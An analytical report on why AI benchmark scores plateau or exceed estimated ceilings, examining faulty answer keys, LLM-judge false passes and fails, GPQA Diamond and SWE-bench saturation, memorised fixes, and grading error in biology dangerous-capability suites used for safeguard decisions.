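Reviewers who read only the items that models failed can inflate scores by mistakenly deleting sound items. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 sound items, and a reviewer deletes five of the ten it failed. The score rises to 94.7 percent and the logit from 2.20 to 2.89, about the same as if the model had halved its failure rate.

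Deleting faulty items can also change the difficulty of the set. Epoch AI removed 14 percent of the problems in Tier 4 but less than 2 percent of those in Tiers 1 to 3, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed Tier 4 problems, their removal alone would have raised its score from 35 to 41 percent. The higher score is fair if the model failed those problems only because they were faulty. But if they were also harder than average, the remaining set is easier than the original was meant to be. Rewriting a problem can also make it easier, since an assumption added for clarity may give a hint.

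A wrong correction can also raise scores, because AI auditors can share the mistakes of the models they check. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* discusses an unsolved problem whose author thinks models fail because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. His own research had shown him that the truth is more subtle. An AI reviewer that made the same assumption would flag a correct answer key as wrong, and the key would be changed unless a human reviewer noticed the mistake.

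Digital Applied argues that higher scores with a stable ranking strongly suggest that the old errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. This is the most likely explanation, especially since Epoch AI followed the AI-assisted review with a human review. But if most models make the same mistake, changing the answer keys to match that mistake would also raise their scores and leave the ranking much the same.

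Human reviewers can introduce errors too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their reviews with those of Gema and colleagues on 100 high-school mathematics questions that both teams had checked. The two teams agreed on all but one question, where Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert on Gema and colleagues' project had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Checks that don't depend on the score provide better evidence. Epoch AI found an error in the statement of one public FrontierMath problem and found that several models had correctly solved the problem as written. Anyone can confirm this by solving the misstated version. Another check is to run the models again on the unchanged problems. If scores rise on those too, something other than the corrections is responsible.

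Epoch AI could do this for all of FrontierMath, but outsiders can check only the twelve public problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists no further corrections since the June release. That is mildly reassuring, because faulty problems are easier to find when the best models fail fewer problems and each failure can be checked.

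## Experiments on grader error

A grader can also lower scores on sound items. The most direct way to measure this is to have two graders grade the same stored answers, because any difference in score must then come from the grading.

### One set of answers, two judges

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied grader error in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They cleaned the set first so that they wouldn't mistake faulty problems for grading errors. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 (14.6 percent) and tagged 247 (5.6 percent) as unsuitable for a grader that only compares final answers. Of the tagged problems, 115 asked for a proof, 61 relied on an image, 54 asked for an estimate and 25 were empty, duplicated or otherwise unusable; a few fell into more than one group.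 Removing the tagged problems left 4,181. The mathematician did not check the answer keys, so some wrong ones remained.

Five models answered these problems, and two language models graded the answers against the key. The graders were Omni-Judge, a cheap open model trained for this task as part of Omni-MATH, and GPT-5 mini, a newer general-purpose model.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Rank | Score from Omni-Judge | Rank |
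|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 1 | 83.4% | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 2 | 87.0% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 3 | 83.5% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 4 | 77.5% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 5 | 74.9% | 5 |

Gemini is 0.30 logits ahead of Kimi with one judge and 0.28 behind with the other, although neither model's answers changed.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed to find out which judge was right. Fourteen cases involved a faulty item, usually a wrong or incomplete key. Among the others, they traced 84 errors to one of the judges, 81 of them (96.4 percent) to Omni-Judge. Most often, it had treated equal expressions as different. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 as the height of a cone because the key gave 1/2 + √93/6.

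The 96.4 percent figure applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed, and they agreed on 92 percent of GPT-5's answers. Taking GPT-5 mini's marks as correct gives a rough estimate of Omni-Judge's overall error rate. GPT-5 mini passed only about 44 more answers than Omni-Judge did, so the 338 disagreements include about 191 false fails and 147 false passes by Omni-Judge. That gives a false-fail rate b of about 5 percent and a false-pass rate a of about 23 percent. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the judges' scores for GPT-5 differed by only one point despite the 338 disagreements.

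*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors cancel exactly when the underlying pass rate q equals a/(a + b). Grader error raises the score when q is below that point and lowers it when q is above. With the rates just estimated for Omni-Judge, the point is about 81 percent, close to GPT-5's score. A model that solved every problem would score only 95 percent. A grader can therefore give accurate scores for today's models and later give better ones scores that are too low, even if its error rates stay the same.

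### Why stronger models can lose more correct answers

The error rates may change as models improve, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often more difficult to compare with a key. For one Omni-MATH problem, the key is a sum of n terms. GPT-5 gave the short formula n(n + 1)/3, rounded up, and Omni-Judge rejected it. The two mathematicians used several language models to help confirm that the expressions were equal.

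Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar problem in three popular rule-based graders. More than 99 percent of the answers these graders passed were correct, but the graders also rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and about 22 percent on one of the more difficult problem sets. One grader rejected about 8 percent of the correct answers from two reasoning models, a higher share than for weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models could solve.

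A model's answer can also be more complete than the key. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of them. For example, when m is 9 and n is 2, mn − 1 is 17, which divides 85. GPT-5 mini, the grader, followed the key and marked the answer wrong, although a weaker model that listed only the key's four pairs would have passed.

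The effect of difficulty is largest when the judge has no answer key. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without a key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, reports that these judges rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. The judges tended to solve the problems themselves for comparison, and their solutions to hard problems were often wrong.

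Zhou and colleagues also compared weak and strong models on problems that all of them had solved at least once. On these problems, judges were slightly less likely to reject a correct answer from a stronger model. This suggests that b rises mainly because stronger models solve problems that are harder to mark, not because their answers are harder to mark.

The Omni-MATH results only partly support the idea that b grows with ability. Gemini, the strongest model by GPT-5 mini's marks, lost the most under Omni-Judge. But Kimi, the second strongest, lost nothing, and Claude, the weakest, lost more than four points. Difficulty had a clearer effect on Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, which lost about 3 points on the easiest quarter of problems and between 7 and 12 on the hardest. But Omni-Judge gave GPT-5 and Kimi higher scores than GPT-5 mini did on the hardest quarter. The experiment shows that grader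 error depends on which model wrote the answer, but five models are too few to establish a trend with ability. The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so it is also unclear why Gemini lost so much more.

### A ceiling that falls as models improve

Suppose that the underlying pass rate rises from 90 to 98 percent while the false-fail rate rises from 2 to 6 percent, with no false passes:

| Underlying pass rate q | False-fail rate b | Ceiling | Published score | True logit | Naive logit |
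|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 98% | 88.2% | 2.20 | 2.01 |
| 92% | 3% | 97% | 89.2% | 2.44 | 2.12 |
| 94% | 4% | 96% | 90.2% | 2.75 | 2.22 |
| 96% | 5% | 95% | 91.2% | 3.18 | 2.34 |
| 98% | 6% | 94% | 92.1% | 3.89 | 2.46 |

The model's failure rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, a gain of 1.69 logits, but the naive logit rises by only 0.45. If b had stayed at 2 percent, the naive logit would have risen by 1.18. A fixed ceiling would therefore explain less than half of the shortfall, and the drop in the ceiling explains the rest.

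The naive logits also rise by only 0.10 to 0.12 at each step. If the rows are a year apart, a forecaster would see slow, steady progress and no sign of a ceiling, while the true logit was rising faster every year. One more step, to a q of 99 percent and a b of 7 percent, would leave the score at 92.1 percent.

False passes would hide even more of the gain, because they raise the weaker model's score more. If the grader also passed 30 percent of wrong answers throughout, the score would go from 91.2 to 92.7 percent and the naive logit would rise by only 0.21.

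An increase in b from 2 to 6 percent is a strong assumption. The share of all items lost to false fails rises from 1.8 to 5.9 percent, while the model solves another 8 percent of the items. If the grader grades the earlier correct answers as before, it must reject about half of the newly correct ones. That is close to the 49 percent found for the hardest problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but judges with an answer key should do better.

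### Measured rates of false passes and false fails

Many studies report only how often a judge agrees with people, which isn't enough to calculate a score ceiling because the ceiling depends on false fails alone. The first three rows below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The last is calculated from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compares a language-model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

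| Grader | Answers marked | False-pass rate a | False-fail rate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | test set with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Language-model judge | legal questions | 3% | 15% |

The legal judge agreed with the human raters on 88 percent of answers but failed 15 percent of the answers that the raters accepted, some because they were correct but not specific enough. If the 15 percent rate held for better models, none could score above about 85 percent.

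Graders of the same type can differ widely. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key.

Grader error can also be very small when the answers are simple. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a set of mathematics exam questions, GPT-5 and a rule-based grader gave the same verdict on 99.31 percent of responses to questions with whole-number answers. GPT-5 was more lenient on 0.50 percent and stricter on 0.19 percent. The comparison covers only the 74 percent of responses in which the rules could find a final answer, and the rest may be harder to grade. If agreement is as high on those, this kind of error will matter little until models score around 99 percent.

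Rubric grading, in which a judge decides whether a response meets each of several written criteria, is harder than comparing an answer with a key. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive language models on HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies about health, and RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers. The models matched the human verdict on 70 to 80 percent of criteria.

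Accuracy in this range leaves the score ceiling almost unknown. Suppose a judge is right on 75 percent of criteria and responses actually meet 70 percent of them. If all the judge's mistakes are false fails, it fails 36 percent of the criteria that responses meet. If all its mistakes are false passes, it fails none of those criteria but passes 83 percent of the ones that responses don't meet. The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. With ten criteria and a 2 percent chance of a false fail on each, a perfect response gets 98 percent of the credit on average. If it must meet all ten to pass, and the errors are independent, it passes only 82 percent of the time.

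Language models acting as judges may also avoid the highest marks. On a set of essays by language learners, 36.3 percent of the human marks were at level 4 or 5, but none of the three models gave more than 4.2 percent of its marks at those levels. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because Rao and Callison-Burch rounded average human ratings up when they fell halfway between levels. The models also didn't see the raters' original instructions. Still, such judges would give little credit to a writer whose work improved from level 3 to level 5.

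### What agreement between graders can show

When two graders disagree on a pass or fail, at least one of them is wrong. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, so their error rates on GPT-5's answers add up to at least 8 percent. Agreement does not show that the graders are right, because both may have made the same mistake.

On 28 of the tagged Omni-MATH problems with a missing image, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. As judges, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. An evaluator who checked only the replies on which the two judges disagreed would have found one of the misgraded replies and missed the other 27.

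Strong judges from different companies share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges were each wrong on 8 percent of items and their errors were independent, fewer than 1 percent of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. With 7.7 times as many shared errors, about 5 percent would be wrong, so requiring two judges to agree only reduces the error rate from 8 to about 5 percent.

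Adding more judges doesn't necessarily fix grader error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent. If their errors had been independent, they would have all been wrong on fewer than one item. Some of those 51 items may have wrong labels.

Agreement between graders is stronger evidence when the graders tend to make different mistakes. The match between GPT-5 and fixed rules on whole-number answers is fairly good evidence, because a program that compares numbers is unlikely to make a language model's mistakes. But graders with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict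 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent.

A weaker judge may make different mistakes from a strong one, but most of their disagreements will be the weaker judge's errors, as with Omni-Judge. Human graders can find shared errors by marking a sample that includes answers on which the judges agree. Their marks can also be used to estimate a and b, which Lee and colleagues' correction formula requires. If the error rates change with model ability, the sample has to include answers from the newest models.

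## Published score series: stalls near a ceiling and scores above it

Most people who follow benchmarks have only a list of models, dates and percentages, and can't mark a sample of answers themselves or run a second grader. The list can show that scores have stopped rising, but faulty items are only one possible cause. On some benchmarks, models have also scored above the ceiling that an audit suggested.

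### GPQA Diamond in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators have tested almost every major model on the same 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. The scores below come from the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an evaluation company. Each model listed had the highest score there of any model released by then.

| Released | Model | Score | Wrong answers out of 198 | Logit | Standard error of the logit |
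|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 73.2% | 53 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 38 | 1.44 | 0.18 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% | 31.5 | 1.66 | 0.19 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 88.1% | 23.5 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 16.5 | 2.40 | 0.26 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 9 | 3.04 | 0.34 |

Progress slowed when measured in percentage points, from a gain of 7.6 in the first three months to 3.8 in the last three. It didn't slow in logits, where the score rose 2.04 over fourteen months, with the largest gain in the last three.

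The record then stopped rising, and on 1 September 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was still first, half a question ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI tests models both with and without worked examples and seems to average the two scores, which would explain the half-questions. It no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, and Epoch AI also calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

The highest score so far is 96.3 percent, for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. That is about seven wrong answers, or a logit of 3.26. If the earlier pace had continued from February, the September record would have been about 98.2 percent, or between three and four wrong answers. The difference is three or four questions, and four wrong answer keys would be enough to explain the stall, since they would lower an expected score of 98.2 percent to 96.2 percent.

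Chance could explain much of it too. If the 198 questions are treated as a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 95.5 percent has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 91.6 to 97.6. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both answer the same questions, but scores still vary from run to run. Record scores also tend to come from lucky runs. The top 21 models on Vals AI's list are within seven and a half questions of each other.

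Whether progress stopped or only slowed by about half also depends on which source is used for one model's score. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, which collects developers' own figures, lists 93.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 94.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and 94.4 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March. If the February score in the table were 94.3 instead of 95.5, its logit would be 2.81, and the record would have kept rising until September, at 0.07 logits a month compared with 0.13 before.

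Gaps between sources can be much larger than that. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.2 percent according to its developer and 90.2 percent according to Vals AI. For an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer claimed 65 percent, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed such gaps to differences in test settings. Other gaps are small enough to be due to chance, such as the one between the 86.4 percent claimed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 84.8 percent that Epoch AI measured, with a standard error of 2.6 points. A forecaster who takes early scores from one source and later scores from another can easily create or remove a bend in the trend.

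### Progress elsewhere in the same months

Scores on other benchmarks kept rising, which suggests that models had not stopped improving in early 2026. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed at most 17 percent of the sound problems in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 passed 88 percent in June, a rise of at least 3.6 logits. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI reports scores of 85.9 and 93.2 percent for the same two models, a rise of 0.8 logits.

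Most of the difference must have a cause other than a ceiling on GPQA. On FrontierMath, the failure rate fell by a factor of about seven. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 28 to 13.5. For the sound GPQA questions to show the same sevenfold drop, both models would have to miss the same 11 or so faulty questions. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro got only nine questions wrong in total, and Astra about seven. One possible cause is that benchmarks differ in how widely their questions vary in difficulty. Models may also have improved more at research mathematics than at answering science questions.

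Two coding benchmarks allow a rougher comparison. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent (0.35 logits) in six months, while scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 2.60 logits in eight months. The tasks are similar, but SWE-Bench Pro started from a much lower score, and the two periods may not match. Some of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro may also come from weak tests.

Composite scores have kept rising. On the Artificial Analysis index of harder evaluations, which Claude Fable 5.1 led, Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On Vals AI's GPQA list, Fable 5.1 is four questions behind the seven-month-old Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the order at the top of GPQA is no longer a good guide to which model is stronger overall. However, index values from different versions aren't directly comparable. The September update changed one coding grader so that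 slow but correct programs no longer fail, which could raise a score without any change in the model.

### GPQA Diamond's ceiling is not known

GPQA Diamond includes only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. This filter should have removed most wrong answer keys, but a validator can pick the keyed option for a wrong reason or share the question writer's misconception.

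Land and Bikel's indicator flagged six GPQA questions, or 3.6 percent of those it could fit, compared with 4.6 percent of items across all seven benchmarks. One of the six asks which genomics problems most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The answer key lists two problems, while the most common dissenting answer adds a third. The disagreement could reflect a wrong key, an honest difference of opinion or a mistake that models share. If all six keys were wrong and no other question was faulty, the ceiling would be 97 percent.

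*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an unreviewed report by an independent researcher, claims that at least 26 percent of the questions are defective, which would imply a much lower ceiling. Given the scores, it is hard to believe that models lose that many marks to defects. Even if all seven of Astra's wrong answers were on defective questions, it would still have matched the key on about 86 percent of those questions. Either most of the alleged defects don't prevent a good answer, or models have learned the keys. The report's summary also gives two different minimum error rates for Humanity's Last Exam, 47 and 58 percent.

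The published scores are compatible with a ceiling between about 96 and 100 percent. Specialists could narrow this range by checking a random sample of the 198 questions, or all of them. Until then, Astra could have anywhere from no real mistakes left to fix, if the ceiling is 96 percent, to seven, if it is 100 percent.

### A study of sixty benchmarks

One benchmark can't show why scores level off in general. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks to find which properties are associated with saturation. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, then added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties and top scores.

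In this study, a benchmark is saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If only the first condition holds, it is stagnated. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models are level and falls toward 0 as they spread out. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

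To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items when they calculate the standard error, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as about 14. With Vals AI's top five scores, this gives GPQA Diamond an index of 0.97, in the highest category, whereas counting all 198 questions would give 0.64, which is moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the full number of items, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less certain than the ranking.

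| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 24 months and over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated; trend not statistically significant |
| Test data | 56 public, 4 private | no clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | no clear difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but also older |
| Templates | 14 with, 46 without | no significant difference |
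| Who wrote the items | experts, crowd workers, programs | expert-written sets less saturated at similar ages |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | more saturation with problems, but those sets are older |

When Akhtar and colleagues put all the factors into one regression, a benchmark's age and its number of items had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index, because a larger benchmark gives a smaller standard error, and so a lower index, even if the five models' scores stay the same. The comparison of public and private test data is weak because it includes only four private benchmarks.

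The last row of the table is the most relevant to ceilings, but it can't show that faulty items cause plateaus. Benchmarks with known problems were 51.5 months old on average, compared with 30.9 months for the others, so people have had longer to find their faults. The category also combines wrong answer keys, which hold scores down, with test questions that leaked into training data, which push scores up.

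The study uses the highest observed score in place of an estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so five models stuck at 30 percent can have the same index as five stuck at 95 percent. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart because good estimates of ceilings rarely exist. A forecaster can use the index to see that a benchmark no longer separates the leading models, but not to learn why.

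### Scores that pass the apparent limit

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3 percent. This is above even the ceiling of 75 to 77 percent calculated by subtracting only the tasks whose faults should make correct solutions fail.

To score 80.3 percent, a model has to pass 587 of the 731 tasks. About 170 tasks were broken in ways that should make correct work fail, according to the agent-assisted count. A model that solved all of the other 561 would still have to pass 26 of the broken ones. It is unlikely to solve them all, and if it solved 90 percent, it would have to pass 82 of the 170, nearly half. The engineers' count gives almost the same result.

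The best SWE-bench Verified score in February 2026 was 80.9 percent, nearly three points below the 83.6 percent ceiling that OpenAI's audit seemed to imply. But if the 31 near-impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82 that the audit found faulty, a model that solved the same 31 could reach about 90 percent by also solving every sound problem. A score above 84 percent would therefore not contradict the audit. At 80.9 percent, such a model would fail about 95 problems, and 51 of them, more than half, would be faulty, even though it had passed more than a third of the faulty problems.

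When a model passes a task that auditors called broken, it may have memorized the fix, the tests may be too weak, or the task may have been hard but not broken.

### Remembered fixes

The original fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems are public, so a model's training data may include some of them. These fixes contain any function names or extra features that the tests require but the problem descriptions omit.

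OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the problem's identifier, description, tests and original fix, and up to 15 turns to elicit details of the problem from the other model. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information had appeared. For the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

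All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. One fix in Django, a web framework, stops a login function from querying the database when the username is missing. Given a hint about the username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change in an astronomy library and the exact wording of the programmer's comment above it. Given only the identifier of another Django problem, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

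These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but not that they used it to score. More direct evidence comes from an attempt at a Django problem whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so it included one. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this adds.

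An experienced Django developer might also remember the parameter from the release notes, and employers would usually call that expertise. The pass is still a problem for forecasters because it depends on knowing how one project developed, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on new code.

Memorization probably explains less of the 80.3 percent score on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's method found fewer and milder cases of it there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

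### Weak tests and tasks that were only hard

A model that gets credit for every SWE-Bench Pro task with weak tests gains about 30 passes by the count of OpenAI's agent-assisted review, or 69 by the engineers' count, and it may not deserve all of them. But these passes can't explain how models scored above 75 to 77 percent, because that estimate already includes them all. The passes above that estimate must come from tasks with strict tests or unclear instructions, or from tasks that the auditors misjudged.

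Auditors can misjudge a task because calling it "broken" often means predicting what a capable programmer could do. The SWE-bench Verified audit counted problems that were "extremely difficult or impossible", so a better model might solve some of them fairly. On SWE-Bench Pro, no flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common verdict. But the two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in only 74 percent of cases, so some verdicts are probably uncertain.

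Both audits chose which tasks to review based on failed attempts, so reviewers who expected faults may also have found them in sound tasks that were just too hard for the models of the time. Some of the 31 near-impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved may have been such tasks. OpenAI attributes these solutions to contamination. The model's own reasoning supports that explanation for `edit_only`, but OpenAI published no such evidence for the others.

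One minus the fault rate is therefore a hard limit on scores only if every fault makes every correct answer fail. A plain wrong label comes closest to this, because a model can match it only by giving a wrong answer. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller speaking Tamil has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1 percent of its test labels are right and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with labelling errors. On a test set with exactly that label accuracy, a model that scored 99 percent would have to match wrong labels on at least 1.9 percent of the items. The estimate is based on 197 clips and one listener. The best model scores 86 percent, so the limit isn't yet a concern in practice.

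A score above the estimated ceiling is a reason to read the model's passing solutions to the items that auditors called broken. In the SWE-Bench Pro task about a table of contents, the hidden tests contradict the instructions, so a model that passes has either ignored the instructions or known something they don't contain. But if a model passed many "broken" tasks with ordinary, correct work, the audit was too strict and the ceiling is higher than estimated.

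## Dangerous-capability suites: biology, chemistry, cyber and autonomy

Developers use dangerous-capability suites to decide whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The suites test skills such as laboratory troubleshooting, breaking into software and working for hours without supervision. Many are private, so outsiders often cannot check whether a disputed item is broken, unlike with SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Many are also small, and developers compare the scores with thresholds, so a few faulty items can change a decision about safeguards.

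OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the model's safety tests, shows how this works. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It uses four biology suites as indicators:

| What the suite measures | Questions | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (the Virology Capabilities Test, VCT) | 350 | 31% | 55.5% |
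| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA, open-ended version) | 108 | 54% | 43.5% |
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 60 | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as passes |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Scores on three of the four are above the threshold, and as a precaution OpenAI treats the models as High. The card doesn't estimate how many answer keys in these suites are wrong. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific never published the 60-question set, so outsiders can't audit it. A good reason for keeping the set secret is that this keeps the answers out of training data.

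All four thresholds are based on human experts' scores, which gives some protection against marking errors. Suppose a grader rejects one correct answer in ten, so experts with a true pass rate of 60 percent score 54. A model with the same ability also scores 54 and correctly meets the threshold. This protection fails when an error affects models and people differently, as refusals do, and it is absent when the threshold is a fixed percentage.

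### Answer keys that few experts reproduce

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, built VCT. It counts 322 questions in the test, while OpenAI counts 350 in the set it uses. Virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A response passes only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

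This rule makes lucky passes rare. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would pass one in 16 four-statement questions and one in 1,024 ten-statement questions. But the rule also means that one wrongly labelled statement makes the key wrong for the whole question. If each label has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 4 percent of four-statement questions and 10 percent of ten-statement questions have a faulty key.

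The 36 expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) averaged 22.1 percent, so another expert's disagreement with an answer key is weak evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the keys are wrong, and an expert matches a sound key 22 percent of the time and a wrong one never. One expert's disagreement then raises the chance that a key is wrong only from 5 to 6 percent, and three independent disagreements raise it to 10 percent. If experts matched sound keys 90 percent of the time, a single disagreement would raise it to 34 percent. An auditor of VCT therefore needs to check the reasoning and literature behind each answer, which takes a virologist far longer than answering the question.

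The 60-question set raises a similar problem. OpenAI's 80 percent threshold is a "consensus" baseline, which seems to mean that the experts' most common answer matched the key on 48 questions and differed on 12. The questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't done the work, so the key may be right on those 12 and most of the experts wrong, but an auditor looking for wrong keys would start with them.

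WMDP is a much larger public set of 4,157 four-option questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, report that at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. This process seems stricter than the one used for MMLU's virology questions, more than half of which turned out to be faulty, but it doesn't give a fault rate for WMDP.

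Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they don't assume that a model with a high score is necessarily dangerous. Marking correct answers wrong is therefore the more worrying error, because it could make a model look safer than it is. This error matters less for WMDP's other purpose, testing methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. If removal works completely, the model guesses at random and scores 25 percent whether the answer keys are right or wrong.

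Several openly available models have scored high enough that errors in the answer key could matter. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4 percent and gpt-oss-120b at 86.3 percent on the 1,273 biology questions. On the 408 chemistry questions, they scored 76.5 and 73.3 percent, with margins of error of more than four points. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had already saturated, though VCT was an exception.

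ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks. Each question is based on a published protocol with a serious error added, and it describes the failed result and asks for a fix. The original is multiple-choice, and OpenAI rewrote 108 questions to require short written answers. Without options to choose from, a model can suggest a different fix that would also work, and the grader has to recognise it.

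In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe a successor with 125 longer and more realistic protocol questions. They told the question writers to choose errors that would cause an unambiguous failure. They also prompt the model to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several changes and could otherwise pass by listing every possibility. But if two errors could explain the result, a model may still fail for naming a good answer that isn't the expected one.

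Scores on the new set are still far below the maximum, with a best of 63.2 percent in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026). At that score, a false-fail rate of 5 percent would reduce the slope of a trend in logits by only about 9 percent.

### Saturation at 48 and 84 percent

GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two of OpenAI's four suites, the 60-question set and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggests that both suites may be saturated and that the drops may be noise, but the best GPT-5.6 scores are only 84.1 percent on the first and 48.0 percent on the second.

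Noise could easily explain the drops. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is 4.7 points on the first suite and 4.0 on the second, TroubleshootingBench. The 4.0 is probably too low, because the 156 questions come from 52 protocols and a model that misunderstands a protocol may fail all three questions about it.

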